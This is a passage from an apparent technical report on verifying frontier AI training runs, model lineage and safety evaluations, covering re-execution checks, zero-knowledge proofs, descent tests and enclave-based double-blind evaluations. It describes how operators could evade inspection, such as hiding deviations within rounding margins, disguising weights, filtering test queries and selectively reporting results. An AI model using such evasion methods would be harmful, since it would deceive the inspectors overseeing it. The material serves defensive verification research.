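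The cluster also needs enough memory, since 12 terabytes would fill 150 H100s and leave no room for the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AFTUNE, that avoids this problem by dividing the training by layers as well as by time. AFTUNE records the values that pass between groups of layers, so a checker can repeat a few layers for a few steps without loading the whole model. The checks run at the operator's own site in a secure enclave, a protected area inside an ordinary processor. The operator would not have to move its files, but the inspector would have to trust the maker of the processor. AFTUNE is designed for fine-tuning, where a customer pays a cloud company to adapt an existing model, and not for a frontier run.

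### A single false minute

Random checks work badly if the operator has falsified very few segments. If one of the 129,600 one-minute segments is false, 300 checks have only a 0.23% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to repeat 95% of the run.

How much this matters depends on the rule. One minute of the example run is about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, too few to affect any of the legal thresholds, so 300 checks are enough for a rule based on the number of operations. But in that minute the model trains on about 400 million tokens, as much text as several thousand books. If the rule forbids certain training data, a developer might hide all of it in one falsely reported minute.

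Tests that take little compute can be run on every segment to help detect a large change made in a short time, since it may cause an unusual jump in the weights. Inspectors can then repeat the segments that look odd, along with a random sample. The hardest falsification to find would be brief and would change the weights no more than ordinary training does. A signed record of every update, as in Liu and Sharma's system, would at least force the operator to falsify that record too.

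### Rounding errors

Even an honest repetition seldom produces exactly the same weights. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four digits, for example:

(1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1,000

1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1,001

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 in turn. In the second, the two are added first, and their sum of 0.8 is large enough to change the rounded total. A training step adds up huge numbers of values on many chips at once. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work and sometimes which chip finishes first.

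The same thing happens when a finished model answers questions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note that running the same model twice on the same input often gives different results for this reason alone. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, there is another source of variation when a model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different part.

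The trusted cluster therefore has to allow for some difference. *SciCheck* and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* both measure it relative to the training itself:

error = distance between the repeated and the declared end weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment.

Suppose that repeating an honestly declared segment of training typically gives an error of 0.5%. To avoid constant false alarms, the inspector might accept errors of up to 1%. An operator could then deviate from the declared training by up to 1% in every segment and still pass the check. This is similar to diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for) in nuclear safeguards, where an operator hides diverted material within the measurement error.

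Small deviations could also add up. Rounding errors in an honest run point in random directions and largely cancel. Over 2,160 hourly segments, errors of 0.5% each would add up to about a quarter of one segment's movement. Deviations of 1% each that all pointed the same way would add up to almost 22 segments' movement, unless later training undid them. Nobody has shown what an operator could achieve within such a margin on a frontier model, so the inspector can't assume it would be very little.

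Inspectors can narrow the margin by comparing the direction in which further training would push the weights, as well as the weights' values. *OVIG* repeats a segment on a different device and calculates this direction for both sets of end weights. If the two sets differ only by rounding, the directions should be nearly the same.

Another way is to use software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that the trusted cluster can check for an exact match. Early versions for serving models reduced speed by about 20%. The developers DeepSeek and Thinking Machines now use such software in production training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%, which would add four or five days to the example run. The trusted cluster would need the same type of chip and, with only 1,000 of them, would have to reproduce the way 100,000 chips divided up their additions.

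Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training material, and if rounding changes one word of an attempt, everything after that word may change too. The cluster would have to treat the recorded attempts as data, repeat only the updates, and check separately that the model could have written the attempts. Karvonen and colleagues' method might work for that check, since it compares each token with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. If the model used a search engine or other outside program during training, the operator would also need to have saved the results, because the program may return different ones the next time.

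### A tap at the edge of the network

A transcript contains only what the operator chose to put in it. The inspector could get independent evidence by recording what goes in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device computes a code for each piece of data that passes through, and the inspector receives the codes and arrival times but never the data. The operator must keep the data and, if the inspector later asks about a code, present the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

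Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Fibre-optic splitters copy the light signal, so the operator can see everything the inspector receives and confirm that it consists only of codes. The device also changes the timing and some technical details of messages, which an operator could otherwise use to send hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device within a few months, with low material costs.

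The tap could show whether and when the text declared for a training run entered the building. The tap would also make it harder to take an undeclared model out, though less so at a site that sends large amounts of data to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token of an answer is sent with about 200 bytes of packaging. If the example site served customers at its maximum of about 20 million tokens per second, it would send out around 350 terabytes a day, and the operator would have to store all of it.

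The inspector would again check a sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records are false. But a two-terabyte model would be only about 0.006% of the data the site would send out in 90 days. If all records were the same size, the inspector would need about 47,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding one belonging to the undeclared model.

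The trusted cluster, not the tap, has to establish whether the recorded inputs really lead to the recorded outputs and whether the work followed the rules. The tap can't detect computation whose results stay in the building. It also can't detect a disk that someone carries out or a hidden radio link, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the facility. Their example also places the device inside the data centre, behind the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. In practice, a boundary tap would therefore need some on-site inspection.

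### Proofs that need no repetition

Cryptography may eventually let inspectors check a training run without repeating it. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can convince an inspector that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the confidential numbers used in it. The proof is a file that the operator's computers produce alongside the result. Checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation, and a false result has a negligible chance of passing. The inspector can check it anywhere, without a trusted cluster, but the operator has to agree to produce it.

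The most advanced example for a large model is FlashProve, which Anthropic released with academic partners in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users today can't tell whether an answer came from the AI model they asked for. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and can attach a proof to every answer.

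Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens per second. This takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, and FlashProve could cover the same number in about nine seconds.

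Errors in the proof software could make all of this worthless, so the team proved the software's main security properties in Lean, which checks each step of a mathematical proof by computer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

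An inspector could use the trusted cluster to confirm that the declared training produced the final checkpoint, then use FlashProve's proofs to confirm that the model answering customers is that checkpoint. The proofs would not show how the checkpoint was trained.

A proof of the training itself would be a far larger undertaking. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so one H100 can prove about 3.74 × 10^12 operations per second. If training operations were no harder to prove, the example run would occupy all 100,000 chips for

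3.1 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 3.74 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 26 years.

Training operations are probably harder to prove. FlashProve commits to a model's weights once, which takes 39 minutes, but training changes the weights at every step, 2.6 million times in the example run. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and works with simplified 4-bit weights, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Training uses more precise numbers, and a proof has to account for how the chips round them.

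Researchers have proved that training was carried out as declared, but only on a very small scale. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. The example model has 100,000 times as many weights, so if the time grew in proportion, proving one update could take more than a day, compared with three seconds to perform it. Jin and colleagues mention a system for language models that covers only a kind of fine-tuning in which most of the weights stay fixed.

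Operators could prove a random sample of steps instead of the whole run. If FlashProve's speed carried over to training, proving 300 single steps would take the example site about 27 hours, and neither side would have to build a trusted cluster. The sample would still miss most falsifications that affect only a few steps. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that two research groups have discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used, but it lists evidence about training in general as a direction for future research.

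Because proofs about finished models are much closer to practical use, some people want international agreements to start there. Monitored chips would run only approved models, and all training on them would stop. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on this approach. Checking training is arguably technically harder, but it would let states permit some training under agreed limits.

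### Other runs beside the declared one

If 300 segments of the example run match, the starting weights were random and the last checkpoint is the released model, the inspector can be confident that the declared data and program lead to that model. But the operator could still have trained it earlier at another site and handed over the codes on schedule while the declared chips did something different. The inspector could make this harder by supplying a new random number every day to determine the order of the training text, since nobody could then complete the run in advance.

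Shavit's original design also included a way to search for undeclared runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that accounts for it. If 5% of the chips at a site had worked on a secret model, snapshots from 59 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that matches no declared transcript, provided the secret model was in memory when the chips saved them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such logging is one to five years away. It would need secure software or hardware in every chip, which makes it an on-site measure.

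Without the snapshots, an inspector can't rule out a second run, even if the transcript is entirely correct. That run could have used chip time that the compute balance can't account for, or chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

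## Testing whether one model descends from another

If an operator can't show that a declared run began with random weights, the run may have started from an undeclared earlier model. Researchers have developed tests to check the finished model for signs of such a parent. They designed most of these tests for companies that suspect someone of reusing their model without permission, but an inspector could also use them to check a model's lineage, the record of the earlier model, data and training steps it came from.

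### Inherited weights, copied behaviour and shared data

A model descends from another by weights if its training started from the other model's weights, as in fine-tuning. Compressed copies also count, as do models made by averaging the weights of several others.

A model descends from another by behaviour when it is trained on the other's outputs. In this process, called distillation, a developer has a "teacher" model answer many prompts and trains a "student" on the answers. If the student started from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's weights, however similar its answers are. Two models may also resemble each other because their developers used the same training text, in which case neither descends from the other.

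A developer can hide most of the computation behind a model by not declaring its parent. Suppose the operator of the example site keeps its 3.1 × 10^26-operation model secret, trains it further with 5 × 10^24 operations, and declares only the further training. The declared total is half the European threshold. The true total is about three times the threshold in California's law, which also counts the original run.

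Knowing a model's parent also matters for safety testing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts designed to defeat one model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. An inspector who doesn't know the parent can't look up its weaknesses or check whether anyone tested it. The inspector also needs to know which of two related models is the parent, because flaws pass only from parent to child.

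### Comparing two sets of weights

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score for two models with the same number of layers and the same width. An inspector can calculate it remotely if both operators have published their weights. Otherwise, the operators have to load the weights onto a trusted cluster, which makes it a boundary method.

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes in a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. Two tables of weights, W_in and W_out, do much of this work. The score compares them as follows:

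1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get a square table, M = W_out × W_in.
2. Subtract the average of M's diagonal entries from each of them. Training produces a similar diagonal pattern in unrelated models, so this part is no evidence of ancestry.
3. Measure how similar the remaining table R is to the one from each block of the other model. Identical patterns have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity of about 0.
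4. Pair up the blocks of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average it over the L pairs:

score = (1/L) × [sum of the similarities between paired tables R].

To set a threshold, the inspector also scores models of the same design that are known to be independent. A suspect model counts as related if it scores higher than all of them.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among the language models, the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004, and the lowest for a related pair was 0.855, from a pair in which the researchers had deleted 70% of the child's weights.

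They then compared the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same design. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The highest score among the seven unrelated models was 0.0004.

The gap is very large, but seven unrelated models are few for a formal test. With this method, the p-value (the chance of such a high score if the models were unrelated) can't fall below 1 ÷ (7 + 1), or 12.5%. To reach a p-value of 1%, an inspector would need 99 independently trained models of the same design, and that many probably don't exist for any frontier model.

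Operators can disguise a model by rearranging its weights in ways that don't affect its answers. On fine-tuned versions of four public models, this removed more than 93% of the signal from a simple comparison of weights but left Thakur and Khoury's score practically unchanged. A stronger attack on a small network reduced the score to the level of an unrelated model and increased the network's error by only 1.5%. Nobody knows how much this attack would degrade a large language model, but if the damage were similarly small, a low score would be little evidence that two models are unrelated.

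The score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. If the operators handed over commitments during training, the dates could settle that, but both models might still descend from a third.

### The order of the training text

If the weights are secret, the inspector can still query the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle the training text at random, so an independent model should not do better on text that came late in another model's run.

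The inspector takes random passages from the suspected parent's training text and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the inspector compares this with the probability from an unrelated reference model:

advantage = log(probability from the suspect model) − log(probability from the reference model).

If the advantage tends to increase with the passage's position in the parent's training, the suspect is linked to that training run. The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 100,000, chance alone would produce a correlation of around 1/√100,000 ≈ 0.003, so 0.02 would be clear evidence.

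Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, all fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, two families of open models. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The three clearest misses were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One model matched the training order of a different dataset from the one its developers had listed, with a p-value of about 10^-60.

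If the suspect model is open to the public, its operator doesn't have to cooperate. In simulations, the test also worked when the interface returned only words, without probabilities. But the inspector needs the parent's training text in its original order, which few developers publish. A declared parent's training transcript would contain it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

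### Shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test that doesn't need training data. The test uses 40 questions selected from 3,000 in MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The parent model consistently gives the same wrong answer to each of the 40, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model does not often make the same mistakes. The inspector asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options rearranged, and calculates the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistakes.

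Zhang and colleagues made 770 comparisons between 56 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 88%. With 40 randomly chosen questions, it would have caught only 14%. Stemma caught 93.5% of the related pairs in another set of comparisons, in which many of the suspect models had extra instructions, retrieved documents or different sampling settings.

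A false-alarm rate of 1% is still a problem if an inspector tests many possible parents. Comparing one model with 100 unrelated candidates would give a 63% chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons were independent.

The inspector needs only written answers from the suspect model, but for the parent model needs both the answers and the probabilities behind them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect's provider may know the general method but doesn't know the questions, and doesn't detect, filter or change the answers to them. This assumption may be reasonable for a company that reused a model carelessly, but not for an operator hiding a parent from an inspector. Because the questions come mainly from one public set, Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing several sets or writing private questions.

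In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, LLMPrint, against operators who try to evade it. LLMPrint uses about 300 artificial prompts, each tuned so that the parent model is slightly more likely to produce one word than another, and checks whether the suspect model shows the same tendencies. In tests covering about 700 fine-tuned or compressed models, it identified 81–98% of the descendants of five open models from written output alone, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5%. An operator who knew the exact prompts could evade LLMPrint completely, but one who knew only the general method almost never succeeded. An inspector would therefore have to keep the prompts secret, and might need new ones after each use.

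LLMPrint did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where it detected only 7% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. They used a scaled-down version with 100 prompts and less tuning, and many of their comparisons were between models that expect differently formatted input. Either could explain the gap, so the original detection rates may not hold in other conditions.

### Family trees

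Ogawa and colleagues try to identify each model's direct parent. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to examples of that task, and the model's descendants keep some of this gain. Suppose a developer trains a base model on math problems and then trains the result on translation. The final model is better than its direct parent only at translation, but better than the base model at both tasks. Compared with a relative that was trained on summaries instead, it is better at some tasks and worse at another.

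The method gives every possible parent and child a score based on these changes:

score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, largest loss).

The score is highest when the child model has gained on one task and changed little on the others. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each, from three base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they used the actual fine-tuning examples, and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would be right about 16% of the time. The method also assumes that the inspector knows the base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and that no model is missing from the tree, which an inspector looking for an undeclared parent can't assume. When they had access to the weights,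 a simple comparison of distances between models found every link in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

### A guarantee for a list of candidates

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for an inspector with a long list of possible parent models. The test measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect model's, and checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest. It stops when the closest remaining candidate is no closer than chance would explain.

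With enough prompts, the resulting list should have at least a 95% chance of containing every true ancestor among the candidates. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 open models with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. With too few prompts, the chance of including every true ancestor sometimes fell below 95%.

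The guarantee doesn't cover parents that are missing from the candidate list. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a company accused of copying could cite a high p-value from this test as evidence that its model does not descend from any of the candidates. But a high p-value only means that the test found no candidate unusually close, which could also happen if the operator altered the model's answers.

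### Distilled, merged and retrained models

Distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its weights. Thakur and Khoury trained students from scratch on their teachers' outputs, and the students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. That is the correct result for a test of inherited weights, but an inspector could miss an undeclared teacher that gave the student much of its ability, along with the computation used to train that teacher.

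Zhang and colleagues did not test whether queries are better suited to finding a teacher. Each of the six distilled models in their benchmark started from an existing open model, and the benchmark counts it as related to that model. For example, a Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek model's answers counts as a descendant of Mistral. Stemma's results therefore show how well it recognises the weights a student started from, not whether it can identify the teacher.

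Merged models are easier to detect. Thakur and Khoury averaged the weights of small networks in different proportions, and the score rose with the suspected parent's share. They counted a merged network as related if that share was at least half, but a regulator might choose a different threshold. A middling score is ambiguous, because it could come from a merger or from long further training like CodeLlama's.

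If a developer retrains a model from scratch on the same data, the new weights show no relationship to the old ones. The unrelated language models that Thakur and Khoury compared had all been trained on the same collection of children's stories, yet they scored close to zero against each other. The training-order test also depends on the order of the data. A Pythia model trained in a different order did not match, but Pythia models of several sizes all matched the same order, even though none had inherited another's weights. A match therefore links a model to a training run's data order but doesn't prove that it inherited any weights. Simple comparisons of models' answers are even less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

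### A parent the inspector has never seen

All these tests compare the suspect model with one the inspector knows, so they can't be used if the operator has never shown anyone the parent. If the operator releases two models with the same secret parent, the inspector might still notice that they are related, because their weights should resemble each other even if the operator declared them as separate runs. Thakur and Khoury's definition of related models includes such siblings, but their main tests compared parents with descendants.

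A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that other evidence gives the inspector a 10% suspicion that a model descends from a certain parent. Stemma flags 88% of related pairs and 1% of unrelated ones, so after a match the probability is

(0.10 × 0.88) ÷ (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

If the initial suspicion was only 1%, a match would raise it to 47%, and the inspector would want a second test of a different kind. If there is no match, a 10% suspicion falls to about 1.4%, but only for the one parent tested and only if the operator did not adapt to the test. This result does not show that the model has no parent. To support that claim, the operator needs a training transcript that starts with random weights.

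### Frontier models behind an interface

None of these studies tested a closed frontier model. The largest models they used are far smaller than the trillion-weight example model:

| Test | Access to the suspect | Needed from the parent | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Weights | 8 billion weights |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities or text | Training text in order | 12 billion |
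| Zhang and colleagues | Text | Probabilities of its answers | 14 billion |
| Hu and colleagues | Probabilities or text | Weights | 20 billion |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities | Probabilities, examples of the fine-tuning tasks | 8 billion |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text | Text | 3 billion |

The training-order test may work better on larger models, because they memorise more. With the same number of passages, the p-value was about 10^-23 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 10^-184 for one with 12 billion. Long further training weakens the test. After an OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^-4. A frontier operator could easily notice that many queries, and could limit or block them.

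Stemma might run short of suitable questions when testing frontier models, since they answer most MMLU questions correctly. If the parent got 95% of the 3,000 questions right, only 150 mistakes would remain to choose from. Some of those would probably be errors in the answer key, where other strong models would give the same answer as the parent. Harder questions could solve this, but someone would have to measure the error rates again with them.

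The operator also controls the interface, so it can withhold probabilities, filter questions or have different models answer different users. Comparing weights on a trusted cluster avoids these problems, provided the operator loads the same model it offers to customers. But Thakur and Khoury's test gives no result if the parent and child differ in depth or width, and a developer may well change both between model generations.

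## Verifying that a safety evaluation took place

An inspector may know how an operator trained a model and which earlier model it came from without knowing whether anyone checked it for dangers before release. Developers and outside specialists check for dangers by running safety evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and others measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Baker and colleagues point out that even a verified score may come from a test that doesn't address the risk that worries policymakers.

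The statement "we evaluated the model" combines five claims:

1. Somebody ran a test.
2. The test was on this model, the one that customers now use.
3. It took place before a certain date, usually the release.
4. It gave the stated result.
5. The evaluators tried hard enough to find out what the model can do.

With good records, inspectors can establish whether a test took place, on which file, when and with what score. The records are much less useful for judging whether a better evaluator would have found something the original test missed.

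### System cards and legal disclosures

Most large developers publish a system card with each new model, a document that describes their tests and the results. Anyone can read it remotely. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the account, so a system card is a declaration that does not provide independent verification.

Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models before release. A report from one of them is better evidence that a test took place, because a second organisation would have to lie too. However, these evaluators depend on the developer for access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note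 that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An unfavourable report might therefore never be published.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no Californian agency routinely repeats the tests.

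The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document the work. Many large developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they normally send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and tests before release. The public may see only a summary. The Commission could use its new power to evaluate models and compare its own results with the fuller report.

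A legal duty to submit a model for testing doesn't guarantee that the test will be finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a proposed American framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer could then truthfully say it had submitted the model, even though CAISI had not finished evaluating it.

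### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Developers often keep adjusting a model after evaluators receive a copy. To show that the tested model is the one in use, the operator can give the inspector a cryptographic commitment to the tested weights. The inspector can then check whether it matches a code computed from the weights used to serve customers.

Someone trustworthy has to compute the second code on the operator's machines. Confidential computing, described below, is one way to do this. The operator could instead attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, as with FlashProve. Two months before FlashProve appeared, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated such proofs as still needing research at frontier scale. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter kind of proof, based partly on statistics, that takes milliseconds instead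 of minutes.

Any later fine-tuning changes the code completely. The inspector can tell that the weights have changed, but not whether the operator fixed a small fault or removed the model's safeguards. Tests of descent such as Stemma don't help, because they usually recognise a model even after fine-tuning. A rule therefore has to specify which changes require a new evaluation.

An operator can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, so the codes still match. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. It can add tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, which may let the model do things it could not do in the test. It can also put a filter in front of the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives an example from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to the card, the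 model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbade. Anthropic disclosed this, but a code computed from the weights could not have revealed it.

The operator could commit to the whole package instead:

code = H(weights, serving software, system prompt, filters, list of tools).

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that a Microsoft cloud service already works roughly like this, with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. The difficulty is the number of packages. An operator that offered one model with three limits on how long it may reason, four sets of tools and ten customers' own system prompts would have 120 packages, and the evaluators may have tested two or three.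 A code also can't guarantee that an outside tool will keep behaving the same way, since a web search may return something different tomorrow.

### Dates and selective reporting

The date is the easiest claim to verify. After a test, the evaluator computes a code from the records and enters it in a public log that nobody can backdate:

entry = H(code of the model, code of the test, result, fresh number).

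The fresh number, like the one in *SciCheck*, shows the earliest date the record could have been made, and the log shows the latest. The release date is public, so anyone can see whether the record or the release came first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests using secure hardware to prove that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training, which would also show when a dangerous ability first appeared.

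A dated entry doesn't show that the result is true, or that it was the only one. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a finding that one frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best scorer. If 27 unsafe versions each had a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be

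1 − 0.9^27 ≈ 94%.

An evaluator who keeps the questions secret can prevent the operator from rehearsing in private and knows how many times the test has run. But sending the questions to the operator's servers discloses them, and they may end up in the next model's training data, on purpose or by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. The evaluator could ask for a copy of the weights instead, but few developers would hand over their most valuable asset.

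### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets two parties combine their secrets on a machine that neither can look into. It relies on secure enclaves, which AFTUNE also uses to check fine-tuning. A confidential evaluation has six main steps:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
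2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The owner of the computer can't read it.
3. As the enclave's software loads, the chip computes a code for each layer, from the basic firmware to the test program, and signs the list. The signed list is called an attestation.
4. The operator and the evaluator each check the signature, make sure that the attestation is new, and compare the codes with those of the software they agreed on.
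5. If everything matches, the operator sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The comparison in the fourth step is useful only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally, its source code is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same codes. Publishing the source code conflicts with the developer's wish to hide how its model works. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

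Confidential evaluation, a boundary method, still requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are secret. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Five rows of data and an old model

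In 2024 the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried such an evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for working on data that stays private. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

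Both organisations used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions. Each side also made a mock, a fabricated file in the same format as its substitute. A researcher wrote the test program using the mocks, and both organisations read and approved it. An enclave in Microsoft's cloud then fetched the substitutes, ran the program and sent the result to the researcher.

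Both sides could see the program, the mocks and a log of every action. The procedure hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and most of the remaining time was spent agreeing on what to run.

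The pilot showed that two organisations can go through the procedure together, but not that either would trust the procedure with something valuable. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed this central milestone. GPT-2 also fits easily on one chip, whereas the trillion-weight example model needs at least 25. Larger clusters might leak information through the timing of messages between chips, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues leave to later research. The pilot also did not link the tested model to one in public use.

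### Gemini behind a locked door

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that in 2026 two outside organisations used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, taken from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

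AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. The technical report gives no scores, so outsiders can learn that the test happened but not how well the model did.

Google could not rewrite all of the model's software with openly available parts, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran in the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Independent experts also can't fully rebuild part of the protected system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Confidential computing is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't conspire against the user, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. This setup is probably good enough to stop test questions from accidentally ending up in training data. An inspector who suspects the operator of cheating would want an enclave in another company's cloud and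 a way to verify the attestation independently.

CAISI is also looking into this kind of test. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential.

### A test certificate that customers can check

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the model's users. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the codes of the model, the test program and the questions to the result. The model later serves customers from a second enclave, which loads only weights with the same code. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model. A customer or inspector could therefore check the test, the model, the date and the result together.

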